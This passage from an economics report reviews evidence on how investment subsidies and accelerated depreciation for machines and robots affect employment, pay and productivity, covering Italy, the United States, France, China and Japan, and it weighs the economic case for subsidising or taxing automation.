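One comparison group was small and medium-sized firms that received no registered public support between 2013 and 2019. Relative to this group, firms that bought digital machines increased employment by about 13 per cent, sales by 20 per cent and total factor productivity by 5 per cent. However, firms that go seven years without public support may have little wish to expand. Firms that used the scheme to buy ordinary machines increased employment by 14 per cent, so the job gains did not depend on digital technology.

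The firms in the other group had applied for the scheme but lost their support, usually because they had planned the investment before applying or had bought equipment that did not qualify. Like Finland's losing applicants, they had wanted to invest. Recipients as a whole gained no more jobs or sales than these firms, and their labour productivity was only about 2 per cent higher. Assets grew by about 13 per cent after 2016 in both groups, though the firms that lost their support took on more debt. Recipients that bought digital machines had a clearer gain in labour productivity, which ITIF's *Adoption of Industry 4.0 Technologies Increased Italian Firms' Productivity* (2023) puts at 3.7 percentage points, but their employment grew less than that of the firms that lost their support.

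Ughi and Mina conclude that the ministry was right to withdraw support from firms that would invest regardless. These firms cannot be used to estimate how much investment the loans caused, because most of them went ahead with a purchase. The job estimates depend on the comparison group, and the gain of 13 per cent disappears when the firms in that group had also been planning to buy machines.

The loans may not have caused even the smaller productivity gain, because a firm that bought a digitally connected machine in 2017 could also claim hyper-depreciation. That tax break was worth about 29,200 euros on a 100,000-euro machine, almost three times the interest contribution.

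## Accelerated depreciation in the United States

Like Italy's tax breaks, bonus depreciation in the United States is open to almost any firm that buys equipment, whether a robot, a computer or a barge. But it is worth more in some industries than in others, which gives researchers a better comparison than the Italian evaluators had. Factories in the industries that benefited most from the tax break invested more and employed more people than other factories, but they became no more productive. Economists still disagree about whether such tax breaks put routine workers out of work, and whether US taxes favour machines over people.

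### Why some industries gain more

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 as a temporary stimulus and has changed the rate many times since.

| Date of purchase | Share of cost deductible at once |
|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | 30%, later 50% |
| 2005 to 2007 | None |
| 2008 to September 2017 | 50% (100% from September 2010 to the end of 2011) |
| September 2017 to 2022 | 100% |
| 2023 to 19 January 2025 | 80%, then 60%, then 40% |
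| From 20 January 2025 | 100% |

Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct part of a machine's cost immediately and the rest on the normal schedule. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a $1,000 computer that a firm would normally deduct over five years, with a tax rate of 35 per cent and a discount rate of 7 per cent. The tax savings are worth $307 without the bonus and $329 with a 50 per cent bonus, a gain of about $21. On the same assumptions, a $1,000 machine with a ten-year schedule gains about $43, because its deductions would otherwise be spread further into the future.

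The tax authority's schedules depend mainly on what a firm uses equipment for. Equipment for cutting timber has a five-year schedule, while equipment for making wood pulp and paper has a seven-year one. Two factories can therefore buy similar machines and gain different amounts from the bonus. The schedules date from the 1980s, and the authorities have not updated them regularly, so they have little to do with how well an industry was doing when the bonus began. Researchers compare industries with slow schedules to those with fast ones. Every industry gains something, so the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups.

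The bonus works like an interest-free loan. In the computer example, the firm pays $140 less tax in the first year and $35 more in each of the next four. Small purchases can also qualify for a full deduction under a separate rule, Section 179, whose yearly limit rose from $24,000 in 2001 to $500,000 in 2011.

### Investment rose most at small firms

Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied more than 120,000 firms. They estimated that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to ineligible assets, by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded 95 per cent more than big ones.

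Firms responded strongly when the deduction lowered their tax bill at once, but not when the savings came only later. A firm that makes a loss, for example, owes no tax this year, so a larger deduction can only reduce its tax in future years. If it discounts at 7 per cent, $140 saved next year is worth $131 today, so the deduction should still matter to it. The lack of response suggests that firms were short of cash or that managers looked mainly at the current year's tax bill.

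The response is large for such a small discount. Curtis and colleagues calculate that the bonus and Section 179 together lowered the cost of investment by only about 2.5 per cent on average between 2001 and 2011. Part of the explanation, as with South Korea's robots, is that a small change in the stock of machines firms want can cause a large change in yearly purchases.

### What happened in factories

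Curtis and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau data to follow the same manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. They compared plants in the third of industries that gained most from the bonus with all other plants.

| Outcome at plants that gained most, relative to others | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment, average after 2001 | +15.8% |
| Capital stock by 2011 | +7.8% |
| Employment by 2011 | +9.5% |
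| Production workers by 2011 | +11.5% |
| Other workers by 2011 | +8.1% |
| Sales by 2011 | About +8% |
| Total factor productivity | No clear change |
| Average earnings per worker by 2011 | −2.7% |

These are relative gains, made while US manufacturing was losing millions of jobs. A plant that would have shrunk from 100 workers to 80 without the larger tax break would have kept about 88 with it. Sales grew no faster than employment, so output per worker did not rise.

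Several checks support the comparison. The two groups of plants followed similar paths before 2001. The stock of equipment, which qualified for the bonus, grew three times as much as the stock of buildings, which mostly did not. Data on whole industries in each state, which include plants that opened or closed, gave similar results for jobs. Chinese imports and the spread of robots were also changing manufacturing in these years, but adjusting for both, and for how much machinery and skilled labour each plant used, reduced the average effect on employment only from 7.9 to 6.9 per cent.

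### Why average pay fell

As in South Korea, lower-paid new hires can reduce average pay without anyone taking a pay cut. If a plant with 100 workers on $50,000 each hires ten more at $35,000, average pay falls by 2.7 per cent, to about $48,600.

Curtis and colleagues similarly found that employment rose most among groups that earn less on average. In the industries that gained most, the share of workers under 35 rose by 3.8 per cent, the share of women by 3.2 per cent and the share of Hispanic workers by 8.5 per cent. The shares of Black workers and of workers with no education beyond high school also rose. These changes account for 91 per cent of the fall in average pay. Once the researchers adjusted for them, the effect on pay lay between a fall of 0.3 per cent and a rise of 1.7 per cent.

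Bonus depreciation therefore brought more jobs to people with weaker job prospects, but did not raise wages as its supporters had promised. In 2017, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had argued that more machinery per worker would raise pay.

### Are machines and production workers complements?

To explain the hiring, Curtis and colleagues use a model that separates the scale effect from changes in how plants produce. If the tax break had only made plants bigger, every input would have grown by the same percentage. The researchers estimate this common growth at about 10 per cent, the average growth of capital, production workers and other staff, weighted by each input's share of costs.

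The number of production workers grew by more than 10 per cent, which in the model implies that capital and production workers are complements. When machines become cheaper, a plant uses more production workers even to make the same output. The number of other staff grew by less than 10 per cent, which implies that they are mild substitutes for machines. The scale effect accounts for about 90 per cent of the rise in production jobs, and complementarity for the rest.

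Curtis and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and production workers is −0.44, where a negative number means that they are complements. The data are consistent with values up to about 0.13, so the two might be very weak substitutes. Both values are far below the 3.8 that Cheng and colleagues estimated for China, but that estimate covers only robots and computer-controlled machines, while the US study covers all kinds of equipment. Curtis and colleagues cite an estimate that robots made up less than 0.3 per cent of equipment investment worldwide in this period, so the US results are good evidence about ordinary factory machinery but weak evidence about robots. The job gains were larger in industries that adopted more robots, but those industries differ from the rest in many other ways.

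The size of the effects is also hard to reconcile with the model. For the model to produce a 10 per cent scale effect, the cost of capital must have fallen by 14.5 per cent, almost six times the 2.5 per cent that the tax rules imply. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to financial constraints. That may be true of small firms, but the factories in a similar sample had 165 workers on average. Another cause, such as stronger demand for these industries' products, may explain part of the growth.

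Another odd result supports the same conclusion. Capital grew by only 7.8 per cent, less than the scale effect, even though it was the input that became cheaper. A plant that minimises its costs should not respond to cheaper machines by using fewer of them per unit of output. When the researchers imposed this requirement in their final estimates, the model still fitted the data closely, so the discrepancy may be only noise.

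In the model, if machines and workers are complements, the bonus should raise investment more where labour is cheap. Investment did rise more in less unionised plants, in states whose laws weaken unions and in places where a few employers dominate the job market.

Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, suggest why firms in both the United States and Finland add workers when they invest but do not change their mix of skills. The skilled people most needed for new machinery often do not work for the firm that buys it. If outside specialists install and program the machines, a study of the buyer's workforce will not include them.

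### Jobs in whole counties

In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019) studied counties instead of plants. They measured the share of each county's workers in 2001 who were in industries with slow tax depreciation schedules. In New Jersey, this share was 16 per cent in Hunterdon County and 56 per cent in Atlantic County. They compared employment in the same industry across counties with different shares.

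Between 2003 and 2012, employment was on average 2.1 per cent higher in a county at the 75th percentile of this measure than it would have been at the 25th. All the growth came before 2006. Total earnings also rose at first, but the gain had almost disappeared by 2012, and average earnings per worker never rose. The industries most at risk of losing jobs to automation gained more than others in the early years and lost more after 2006.

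A third of the workers in the slow-schedule industries were in hotels and restaurants, so these results are not mainly about factories. This may be one reason the job gains faded in the counties but kept growing in the plants that Curtis and colleagues followed.

In their first draft, Garrett and colleagues estimated that each job cost $53,000. Three months later, they revised this to between $20,000 and $50,000. They calculated both figures from the same number of jobs, 6.24 million, which they got by applying the county estimate to all 109.3 million US workers. For the higher figure, they divided the Treasury's estimate of the cost, $311 billion over ten years, by the number of jobs. But the Treasury compares the bonus with deductions that follow a machine's actual loss of value, and the normal tax schedules are already more generous than that. Measured against the normal schedules, the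 cost was about $124 billion, which gives the lower figure.

The 6.24 million jobs would be almost 6 per cent of national employment, a large effect for a tax break that made equipment about 2 per cent cheaper. The figure rests on the assumption that no exposed county gained jobs at another county's expense. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge their design cannot show whether national employment rose or fell. The cost per job covers ten years, and the jobs lasted for much of that period. The cost per job per year is $2,000 to $5,000, close to the British researchers' $2,500, which is based on a single year's spending.

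### Fewer routine jobs at small firms

Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied Section 179, which allows a full deduction for small purchases and also affects state taxes. States adopted the higher federal limits at different times, and only small businesses qualified, so the researchers could compare eligible and ineligible firms as the limits changed.

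When a state made its depreciation rules more generous, eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and employed more skilled workers. Within two years, they also cut the number of employees doing routine tasks. The job gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the firms' total employment did not change significantly.

Curtis and colleagues found the opposite for routine workers, whose numbers rose at least as much as other workers' did. Both results can be right, because the studies cover different machines. Tuzel and Zhang had data on computers, which can take over routine office work such as bookkeeping. Firms write off computers over a short period for tax purposes, so the comparison Curtis and colleagues made mostly picks up the effect of heavier factory equipment, which needs people to run it. In Finland, too, firms with more graduates spent more on IT but hardly more on machinery.

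The scale effect may also differ. A factory that sells nationwide has more room to grow than a small business with local customers, so it can more easily keep its routine workers.

The incentive in Tuzel and Zhang's study was also very small. At a state tax rate of 6 per cent, deducting $100,000 of computers at once instead of over five years is worth only about $740, so it is surprising that this changed whom firms employed. States may have changed their limits along with other policies, but comparing eligible with ineligible firms in the same state should remove much of the resulting bias.

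### Does the tax code favour machines over workers?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that it does. They estimated how much of the return to each input goes to the government in taxes on companies, owners, lenders and workers.

| | Around 2000 | 2010s | After the 2017 tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 25% | 25.5% | About 25% |
| Equipment and software | About 20% | About 10% | About 5% |

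More generous depreciation explains about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. When a firm deducts the whole cost of a $1,000 machine at once, a tax rate of 21 per cent cuts its tax bill by $210, and the state later takes 21 per cent of what the machine earns. The firm pays 79 per cent of the cost and keeps 79 per cent of the earnings, so its rate of return is the same as if there were no company tax. If it borrows the money, it can deduct the interest too, and the tax can become a subsidy.

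Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this leads firms to automate tasks where the machine is barely better than the worker. Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year, of which $15,300 goes to the state, and a machine can do the same job for $59,000. The firm saves $1,000 by automating. If the worker does not find another job, the state loses $15,300 in tax and the worker loses income too. If the worker quickly finds a similar job, the state loses nothing, so the argument depends on displaced workers having trouble finding equally good work. The paper cites studies in which workers who lose a job earn 5 to 25 per cent less in the long run.

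One study used a model to compare the tax system of the 2010s with several reforms. These include an automation tax that would apply only to machines that take over tasks where workers still have an advantage.

| | 2010s system | Best taxes on capital and labour | Automation tax only | Automation tax and lower capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 10% | 26.7% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Tax on labour | 25.5% | 18.2% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
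| Automation tax | None | None | 10.2% | 12.9% |
| Employment | – | +4.0% | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Welfare, as a share of consumption | – | +0.38% | +0.09% | +0.14% |

If the government could choose the best taxes on capital and labour, it would not need an automation tax. If it cannot cut taxes on labour, an automation tax helps, and it can make sense to lower the tax on other machines at the same time. For example, a cheaper welding robot on an already automated line raises output without displacing anyone.

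The gains in welfare are small in every case, and they depend heavily on how savers respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 0.65 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in its after-tax return. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, points to estimates of 6 to 14 per cent. If capital responds that strongly, taxing it shrinks the stock of machines and makes workers less productive. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Robert Hall suggested that the best tax on capital would be around 10 per cent if its supply were infinitely responsive, about the US rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that capital may be very responsive for a single firm but much less so for the whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusion that the tax system is biased still holds if the response is 1 per cent, but that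 is far below Zwick's figures.

Zwick also doubts that bonus depreciation could have caused much automation. It changes only the timing of deductions, which is worth little when interest rates are low, as they were in the 2010s. He thinks the estimated tax rates on equipment may be too low because they reflect the tax that firms save in the early years but not the extra tax they pay later. He adds that the evidence is stronger for import competition than for automation as a cause of falling factory employment.

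Lawrence Katz, another discussant, asked how tax officials could tell which machines displace workers. He gave the example of driverless lorries, which might replace many drivers but could also make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear. Acemoglu accepted that the automation tax might be impractical and said the government could instead reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes.

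Supporters of the deduction say that ordinary depreciation is biased against machines. Tax Foundation's *Bonus Depreciation Helps Disadvantaged Workers* argues that spreading deductions over years makes them worth less than the machine's cost, which discourages investment. Firms already deduct wages at once, and a full deduction treats machines the same way. This answers the complaint about company taxes, but income and payroll taxes still make workers more expensive.

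The factory studies found that cheaper equipment did not reduce jobs at the plants that gained most, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that subsidies for automation destroy jobs. But none of them tested another claim by Acemoglu and colleagues, that cutting taxes on labour would have created many more jobs than the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018.

### The permanent deduction of 2025

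In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made the 100 per cent deduction permanent for equipment acquired after 19 January that year. The rate had been falling by 20 points a year and would have reached zero in 2027. The Act also gives a temporary full deduction for new factory buildings and raises the Section 179 limit to $2.5 million. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the permanent deduction for equipment would cost about $363 billion over ten years.

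The deduction is larger than the 50 per cent bonus of the 2000s, but each dollar deducted saves less tax because Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the deduction is worth about $26 on a $1,000 computer and $52 on a machine with a ten-year schedule, in both cases only a fifth more than the 50 per cent bonus. If firms respond to the discount as they did before, the effect on investment should be similar in size. Interest rates are higher than in the 2010s, which makes early deductions more valuable.

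Curtis and colleagues needed ten years of data to measure the full effect on jobs, so a comparable study of the 2025 law is years away. Their data end in 2011, before most of today's robots and AI systems existed.

Making the deduction permanent could also change how firms respond. Garrett and colleagues suggest that firms first treated the bonus as temporary and used it to replace old equipment or bring forward planned projects, which created jobs. After 2008, firms may have expected the bonus to last and reorganised production around machines, which would explain why job growth stopped. If so, a permanent deduction will create fewer jobs than the early bonus did. Curtis and colleagues think that firms expected renewals all along. They cite evidence that in 2006, when there was no bonus, firms still invested as if the rate were between 25 and 50 per cent. If they are right, making the deduction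 permanent will change less.

The national effect will also differ from the effect on the plants that gained most. *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes* (Chodorow-Reich, 2025) holds the number of workers fixed when calculating the long-run effect of business taxes on the national capital stock. Under that assumption, the deduction would give each worker more machinery and might raise wages everywhere, but it would add few jobs overall. Comparisons between plants or counties would miss a wage increase that happened everywhere.

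The new law covers computers, including the servers in AI data centres, as well as factory machines. Because computers have a short depreciation schedule, each dollar spent on them brings about half the tax benefit of a dollar spent on a machine with a ten-year schedule.

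## Why the results differ, and what happened outside the subsidised firms

Most of the programs led firms to buy more machines, and employment usually rose at the subsidised firms. Productivity hardly rose anywhere. The tables compare eight programs, using figures from the best study of each. South Korea's figures show what happened when the government took money away.

| Program | Subsidy | Who could get it | What researchers compared |
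|---|---|---|---|
| Dongguan, from 2014 | Grant of 10–15% | Larger manufacturers that cut their workforce | Nothing; the city counted projects |
| Chinese cities, 2014–2023 | Grants averaging 17.5% of a robot's price | Most robot buyers, often only for local robots | Cities with and without subsidies |
| Japan's factories, 2014–2017 | Full deduction or 5% credit | Firms buying most kinds of machinery; new only for larger firms | Larger and smaller firms |
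| Japan's nursing homes, 2017 | Up to 100,000 yen per robot | Nursing homes | Prefectures with larger and smaller plans |
| South Korea, 2018 cut | Credit reduced by 2 points | Medium-sized and large firms lost; small firms did not | Affected and unaffected firms; Korea and Japan |
| Finland, 1994–2018 | Grant of 15–35% | Mostly small manufacturers, chosen by officials | Winners and rejected applicants |
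| Italy, 2020–2023 | Credit of 20–50% on the first €2.5 million | Any firm buying listed, connected machines | Firms that claimed and firms that did not |
| United States, from 2002 | Earlier deduction, worth about 2.5% of the cost of investment | Almost any firm buying equipment | Industries that gained more and less |

| Program | Machines | Productivity | Jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
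| Dongguan | 76,000 by official count | No reliable estimate | 200,000 workers "freed" by official count | No estimate |
| Chinese cities | Robot patents +13.6%; purchases unknown | Revenue per worker about +2% at large firms | +5.8% at large firms | No estimate |
| Japan's factories | Chance of buying a robot +2.5 points a year | No gain | +2.0% | No estimate |
| Japan's nursing homes | More robots where prefectures planned more subsidies | No clear change in revenue | About +30% care workers, very uncertain | No estimate |
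| South Korea | 28% fewer new robots than Japan | No estimate of TFP | No clear change | No estimate |
| Finland | €1 to €1.50 of extra machinery per euro | No change | +23% | $44,000 |
| Italy | €1.50 to €2 of extra investment per euro | No clear gain in most groups | +0.7 to 3.4% | €109,000–270,000 |
| United States | Investment +15.8% | No change | +9.5% | $20,000–50,000 |

The costs per job can't be used to rank the programs, because the Finnish and Italian figures count jobs at subsidised firms, while the American figure comes from applying an estimate for counties to the whole country.

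### Why some programs added more jobs than others

Differences in study design explain part of the variation in results. Italy's subsidised loans, for example, seemed to create jobs when researchers used one comparison group but not when they used another. Design does not explain all of it, though, because some of the larger effects come from two of the better-designed studies, in Finland and the United States.

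The type of equipment subsidised probably matters more. The American, Finnish and Italian programs paid for ordinary machinery as well as robots, and ordinary machinery usually needs an operator. In a study of French manufacturers, Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimated how many jobs firms lost when they were more exposed to robots. When they widened the definition to include other machines for lifting, handling, loading and welding, the estimated loss fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. They also cite work by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, who used the same French data and found that investment in industrial equipment of all kinds raised employment. A program that pays for ordinary machinery as well as robots will therefore tend to look better for jobs than one that pays for robots alone.

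Small firms responded more than large ones in Britain, Italy and the United States, but Ma found that large firms gained in China. Part of this conflict arises because the studies define "large" differently. The average Finnish grant winner had 17 workers and perhaps 150,000 euros of revenue per worker, which would have put it close to Ma's threshold for a large firm, about $3 million in annual revenue. Access to credit may explain the rest. Dongguan and Finland both paid subsidies after the purchase, so firms had to fund it first, but few of Finland's small manufacturers said they had trouble borrowing.

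The product also matters because a firm that makes standard goods in long runs can grow only by selling more of them, usually at a lower price. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found smaller job losses in industries where customers respond more strongly to prices. Their estimates imply that the loss disappears where customers buy about 9 per cent more for each 1 per cent off the price, a very strong response. The difference between industries is not statistically significant, so this threshold is only a rough guide. Finland's piston maker and firms like it could instead grow by selling goods they could not make before.

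A labour shortage helps to explain why Japanese nursing homes with robots did not shrink, but employers in Dongguan also complained of a shortage and still cut their workforces.

Finally, the results depend on when the measurement ends. The gains in American factories were still growing after ten years, while those in American counties had stopped by 2006. The Italian data follow firms for one to four years. French robot importers led in hiring before their first purchase, but that lead gradually disappeared over the next five years, so a study that ended after one year would have recorded only the growth.

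### Robot users and their rivals in France

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, identified almost every manufacturer in France that bought a robot between 2010 and 2015, which let them study both the buyers and their rivals. They combined a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files showing which firms used accelerated depreciation for robots. Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers had bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers.

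Hours worked grew by 10.9 per cent more at the robot buyers than at similar firms in the same industry and area, and value added by about 20 per cent more. The labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points.

To measure the effect on rivals, the researchers calculated the robot buyers' average share of the markets each firm sold in, weighted by the firm's sales in each market. Suppose two firms mainly make furniture, but one gets 10 per cent of its sales from metal parts and the other gets 40 per cent. If robot buyers make half of all metal parts and no furniture, the first firm's exposure is 5 per cent and the second's is 20 per cent. A rise of ten percentage points in exposure went with 2.5 per cent less employment (standard error 1.1), so the second firm's employment would have grown by almost 4 per cent less than the first's.

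Robot buyers employed 20 per cent of the workers, and in the estimates that count large firms more heavily, their employment grew by 3.5 per cent more than that of other firms. This raised total employment by 0.7 per cent, but losses at competing firms reduced it by 3.9 per cent, leaving a net fall of 3.2 per cent. In *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* (Dizikes 2020), Acemoglu said the buyers were "expanding at the expense of their competitors".

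The net fall depends on weighting firms by size. If every firm counts equally, the gain at robot buyers is 10.6 per cent and the loss at rivals is 1.05 per cent for each ten points of exposure. The same calculation then gives a net rise of about half a per cent. Weighting by size makes more sense for a question about total jobs, because large firms employ most workers. But the weighted gain at robot buyers has a standard error of 2.2 points, so even its sign is uncertain.

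The study also shows only associations, since growing firms are more likely to buy robots. It leaves out any jobs that more productive manufacturers created in other industries. Even so, losses like these could greatly inflate the estimated gains from a subsidy, though probably least where the subsidised firms are small and make specialised products, as in Finland.

### Exposure to robots in France

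Bonfiglioli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of robots from the effect of growing demand by scoring each firm's exposure to robots. One part of the score was the share of the firm's workers who, in 1994, before most robots arrived, had jobs that robots could take over, such as welding or assembly. The other was imported robots' share of the capital owned by other firms in its industry. They multiplied the two because a firm is exposed only if robots suit both its workers' jobs and its industry.

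More exposed firms lost jobs relative to others. A typical maker of car parts, for example, lost about 0.3 per cent of its workforce a year compared with a typical winemaker, or about 3 per cent over ten years. Value added per worker rose, but sales did not clearly change. When the researchers applied their estimates to firms that had imported robots, they calculated that adoption reduced employment by 2.8 per cent a year relative to other firms, which would amount to a quarter of the workforce over ten years.

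Two of the study's checks weaken this conclusion. First, the job losses were just as large among firms that never imported a robot. The researchers suggest that some of these firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, but the score may also reflect other changes that hurt firms with many manual workers. The researchers adjusted for several such changes, including differences in trade across industries. Second, when they measured each industry's exposure by the number of robots in the United States, the estimated job losses disappeared. This test is much cruder than the main one because the American data cover only 13 broad industries.

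The two French studies also reach different conclusions about prices, on which the scale effect depends. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bonfiglioli and colleagues noted that productivity had risen while sales had barely changed, and suggested that firms had kept part of the savings from robots as higher profit margins. Acemoglu and colleagues found in export price data that robot buyers had cut their prices. If both are right, firms may pass on more of their savings where they face foreign competition.

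### Workers in Chinese cities

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed people instead of firms. They used a national survey that interviewed the same people every two years from 2010 to 2016, so it also covered those who had lost their jobs or worked in firms without robots.

The researchers had no count of robots in each city, so they took the number of robots per 1,000 workers in each industry nationwide, multiplied it by the industry's share of the city's employment in 2000, and added up the results. If carmakers nationwide have 40 robots per 1,000 workers, a city with 10 per cent of its workers in car-making gets 4 robots per 1,000 workers from that industry. They used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries as an instrument, because a boom in one Chinese city could not have caused it.

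A rise of one standard deviation in a city's exposure reduced people's chance of having a job by about 5 percentage points, or 7 per cent. Hourly pay fell by 8 per cent, but those still employed worked 8 per cent more hours, so their annual earnings did not change significantly. The losses fell mainly on less educated workers, and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. Older workers retired earlier, and younger ones took more technical training.

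An earlier version of the study, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), also compared cities between 2000 and 2016. More exposed cities had lower wages and fewer jobs in state-owned firms, and more exposed provinces had more strikes over layoffs and pay. The researchers link the concentration of job losses in state-owned firms to evidence that these firms got more innovation subsidies. However, the survey by Cheng and colleagues found that state-owned firms were no more likely than private ones to use robots. Many state-owned firms were also cutting jobs for other reasons in the early 2000s. The 2019 estimate of the fall in people's chance of having a job was 3 per cent, less than half the later figure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

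These losses can exist alongside the job gains that Ma found, which cover only large firms. Unlike Ma, Giuntella and colleagues did not examine subsidies, and a city could have many robots without subsidising any of them.

### Cheaper robots in Japan

In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi and colleagues found the opposite. They used the prices of each type of robot in shipment records from 1978 to 2017. The price of welding robots fell much more than that of assembly robots. Vehicle makers use many welding robots, so their robot prices fell more than those of electrical machinery makers, who mostly use assembly robots. The researchers compared 13 industries in eight years and found that when robots became 1 per cent cheaper, an industry used 1.54 per cent more of them and employed 0.44 per cent more people.

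Output also grew, and almost all of the extra sales were in Japan, so the job gains did not come mainly from foreign competitors. The results were similar when the researchers used the prices of exported robots, which Japanese buyers are less likely to influence.

A subsidy should create far fewer jobs than these estimates imply, because it makes robots cheaper but not more capable. The researchers explain that robots became able to do more tasks as their prices fell, and their estimates include the effect of both changes. When robots became 1 per cent cheaper, product prices fell by 0.26 per cent in the estimate that excludes electrical machinery, which has unreliable price data. For the lower price of robots alone to do that, robots would have to account for 26 per cent of production costs, far more than they do. The estimates imply that a 5 per cent discount would raise employment by 2.2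 per cent. This is close to the 2.0 per cent that the same researchers estimated for the tax incentive of 2014, but the match is probably a coincidence.

The researchers also compared local labour markets in Japan, and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by about 1.9 per cent and hourly pay by 4 per cent, while average hours fell by 1.9 per cent. In the comparable American estimate, employment fell by about 1.6 per cent. But the population of the Japanese areas grew by almost as much as employment, and the share of people with jobs did not clearly change. Many of the new jobs must have gone to people who had moved there, so employment in Japan as a whole probably rose much less.

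### Why the studies disagree

The studies examine different kinds of change. The Japanese study looks at what happened as robots became cheaper and better, which should help whole industries expand. Bonfiglioli and colleagues, and Giuntella and colleagues, compare places or firms by how many of their jobs could be automated. Acemoglu and colleagues compare robot buyers with their rivals. The scale effect is easiest to see in the Japanese study, and the displacement effect in the others.

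Timing may also matter. A column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes Japan as unusual because it adopted robots very early and made them domestically. Japan's robots spread over four decades, while most of China's arrived after 2010, so Chinese workers and schools had much less time to adjust. Domestic production is a weaker explanation, because the Japanese result barely changed when the researchers left out workers who made robots.

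The researchers put more weight on Japan's employment practices. Long-term contracts and pay that rose with seniority gave workers less reason to oppose robots, and each union represented a whole company rather than a single trade. A welder replaced by a robot could move to another job in the same firm. But in Dongguan, workers often left within a year, and firms had little reason to retrain them.

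None of these studies measures the effect on a whole country, because local comparisons miss any change that happens everywhere. Dizikes reports an American estimate that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, but economists can produce such a figure only by combining local comparisons with a model of how regions trade. Whether the estimated national effect is positive or negative therefore depends partly on the model.

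### The case for a subsidy

Higher employment at subsidised firms is not enough to justify a subsidy, since the workers might otherwise have had jobs elsewhere. The economic case for a subsidy depends on firms buying too few machines without one.

Results differ partly because some firms cannot borrow. If a machine would earn 8 per cent a year and a bank charges 5 per cent, buying it makes the economy richer, but a small firm without collateral may not get the loan. A subsidy helps such firms only if it reaches them before they have to pay for the machine. Otherwise it can widen the gap between them and firms that borrow easily, as in Ma's model of Chinese cities. Cheaper credit, as in China's program for imported equipment, is a more direct remedy.

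The other reason is that knowledge spreads. Suppose a machine costs 100,000 and is worth 96,000 to the first firm in a town to buy one. Three neighbours each save 3,000 by copying its set-up or hiring its technicians. The total benefit is 105,000, but the first firm will not buy without a grant of at least 4,000. Once everyone knows how to use the machine, the next buyer teaches nobody anything, so this argument supports temporary help for early users of a new technology and not a permanent tax break for all machinery.

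The studies here show little sign of such learning. French firms' value added did not rise when their competitors bought robots, and the estimate suggests it fell. A five-year study could miss slower learning, and rivals may not be the firms that learn most.

### The case for a tax

Other economists argue for taxing automation, at least for a while. Their models start from the losses of displaced workers. If the government could compensate each of them directly, it could let firms automate freely and share out the gains. In practice, income tax depends on people's earnings, not on whether a robot has reduced them.

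Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, show that a tax on robots can be worthwhile if robots widen the gap between high and low wages. Slowing the spread of robots narrows that gap, so the government can reach the same distribution of living standards with lower income tax rates, which discourage less work. The best robot tax balances this benefit against the output lost because firms use fewer robots. Its size depends mainly on how much robots change wages at different levels of income, so they did not need a detailed model of how robots and workers share tasks.

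Their April 2022 draft used American estimates of the effect on wages and put the tax at 3.8 to 6.4 per cent of a robot's value. The published range is 1 to 3.7 per cent, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). On a robot costing $22,000, that is $220 to about $810. South Korea's cut of $440 per robot falls within this range, although it only made a subsidy smaller. The average Chinese city subsidy of 17.5 per cent was many times larger than the tax and worked in the opposite direction.

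Costinot and Werning found that the best tax on robots may fall as robots spread, even if inequality rises, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. They rely on evidence that robots hurt low-paid workers more than others. In Japan, by contrast, hourly pay rose by 3.4 per cent for high-school graduates and 4.3 per cent for university graduates with each extra robot per 1,000 workers. With such a small gap between the two groups, their argument would support a much lower tax.

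In the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022), people choose an occupation when they are young, and those already in routine jobs cannot switch. The government should tax robots only until these workers retire, because younger people can avoid routine work. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes that would slow the automation of routine jobs.

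These arguments are about sharing income more equally, but Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that a government should slow automation even if it does not care about equality. Displaced workers take time to find new work and often cannot borrow to cover the gap. Suppose automating a job costs a worker 10,000 this year while she retrains, and raises her income by 11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the later gain is worth 10,476 today, which is more than she loses. But if she has no savings and cannot borrow, she may need 12,000 next year to make up for losing 10,000 now. The firm uses the market interest rate, so it automates too soon.

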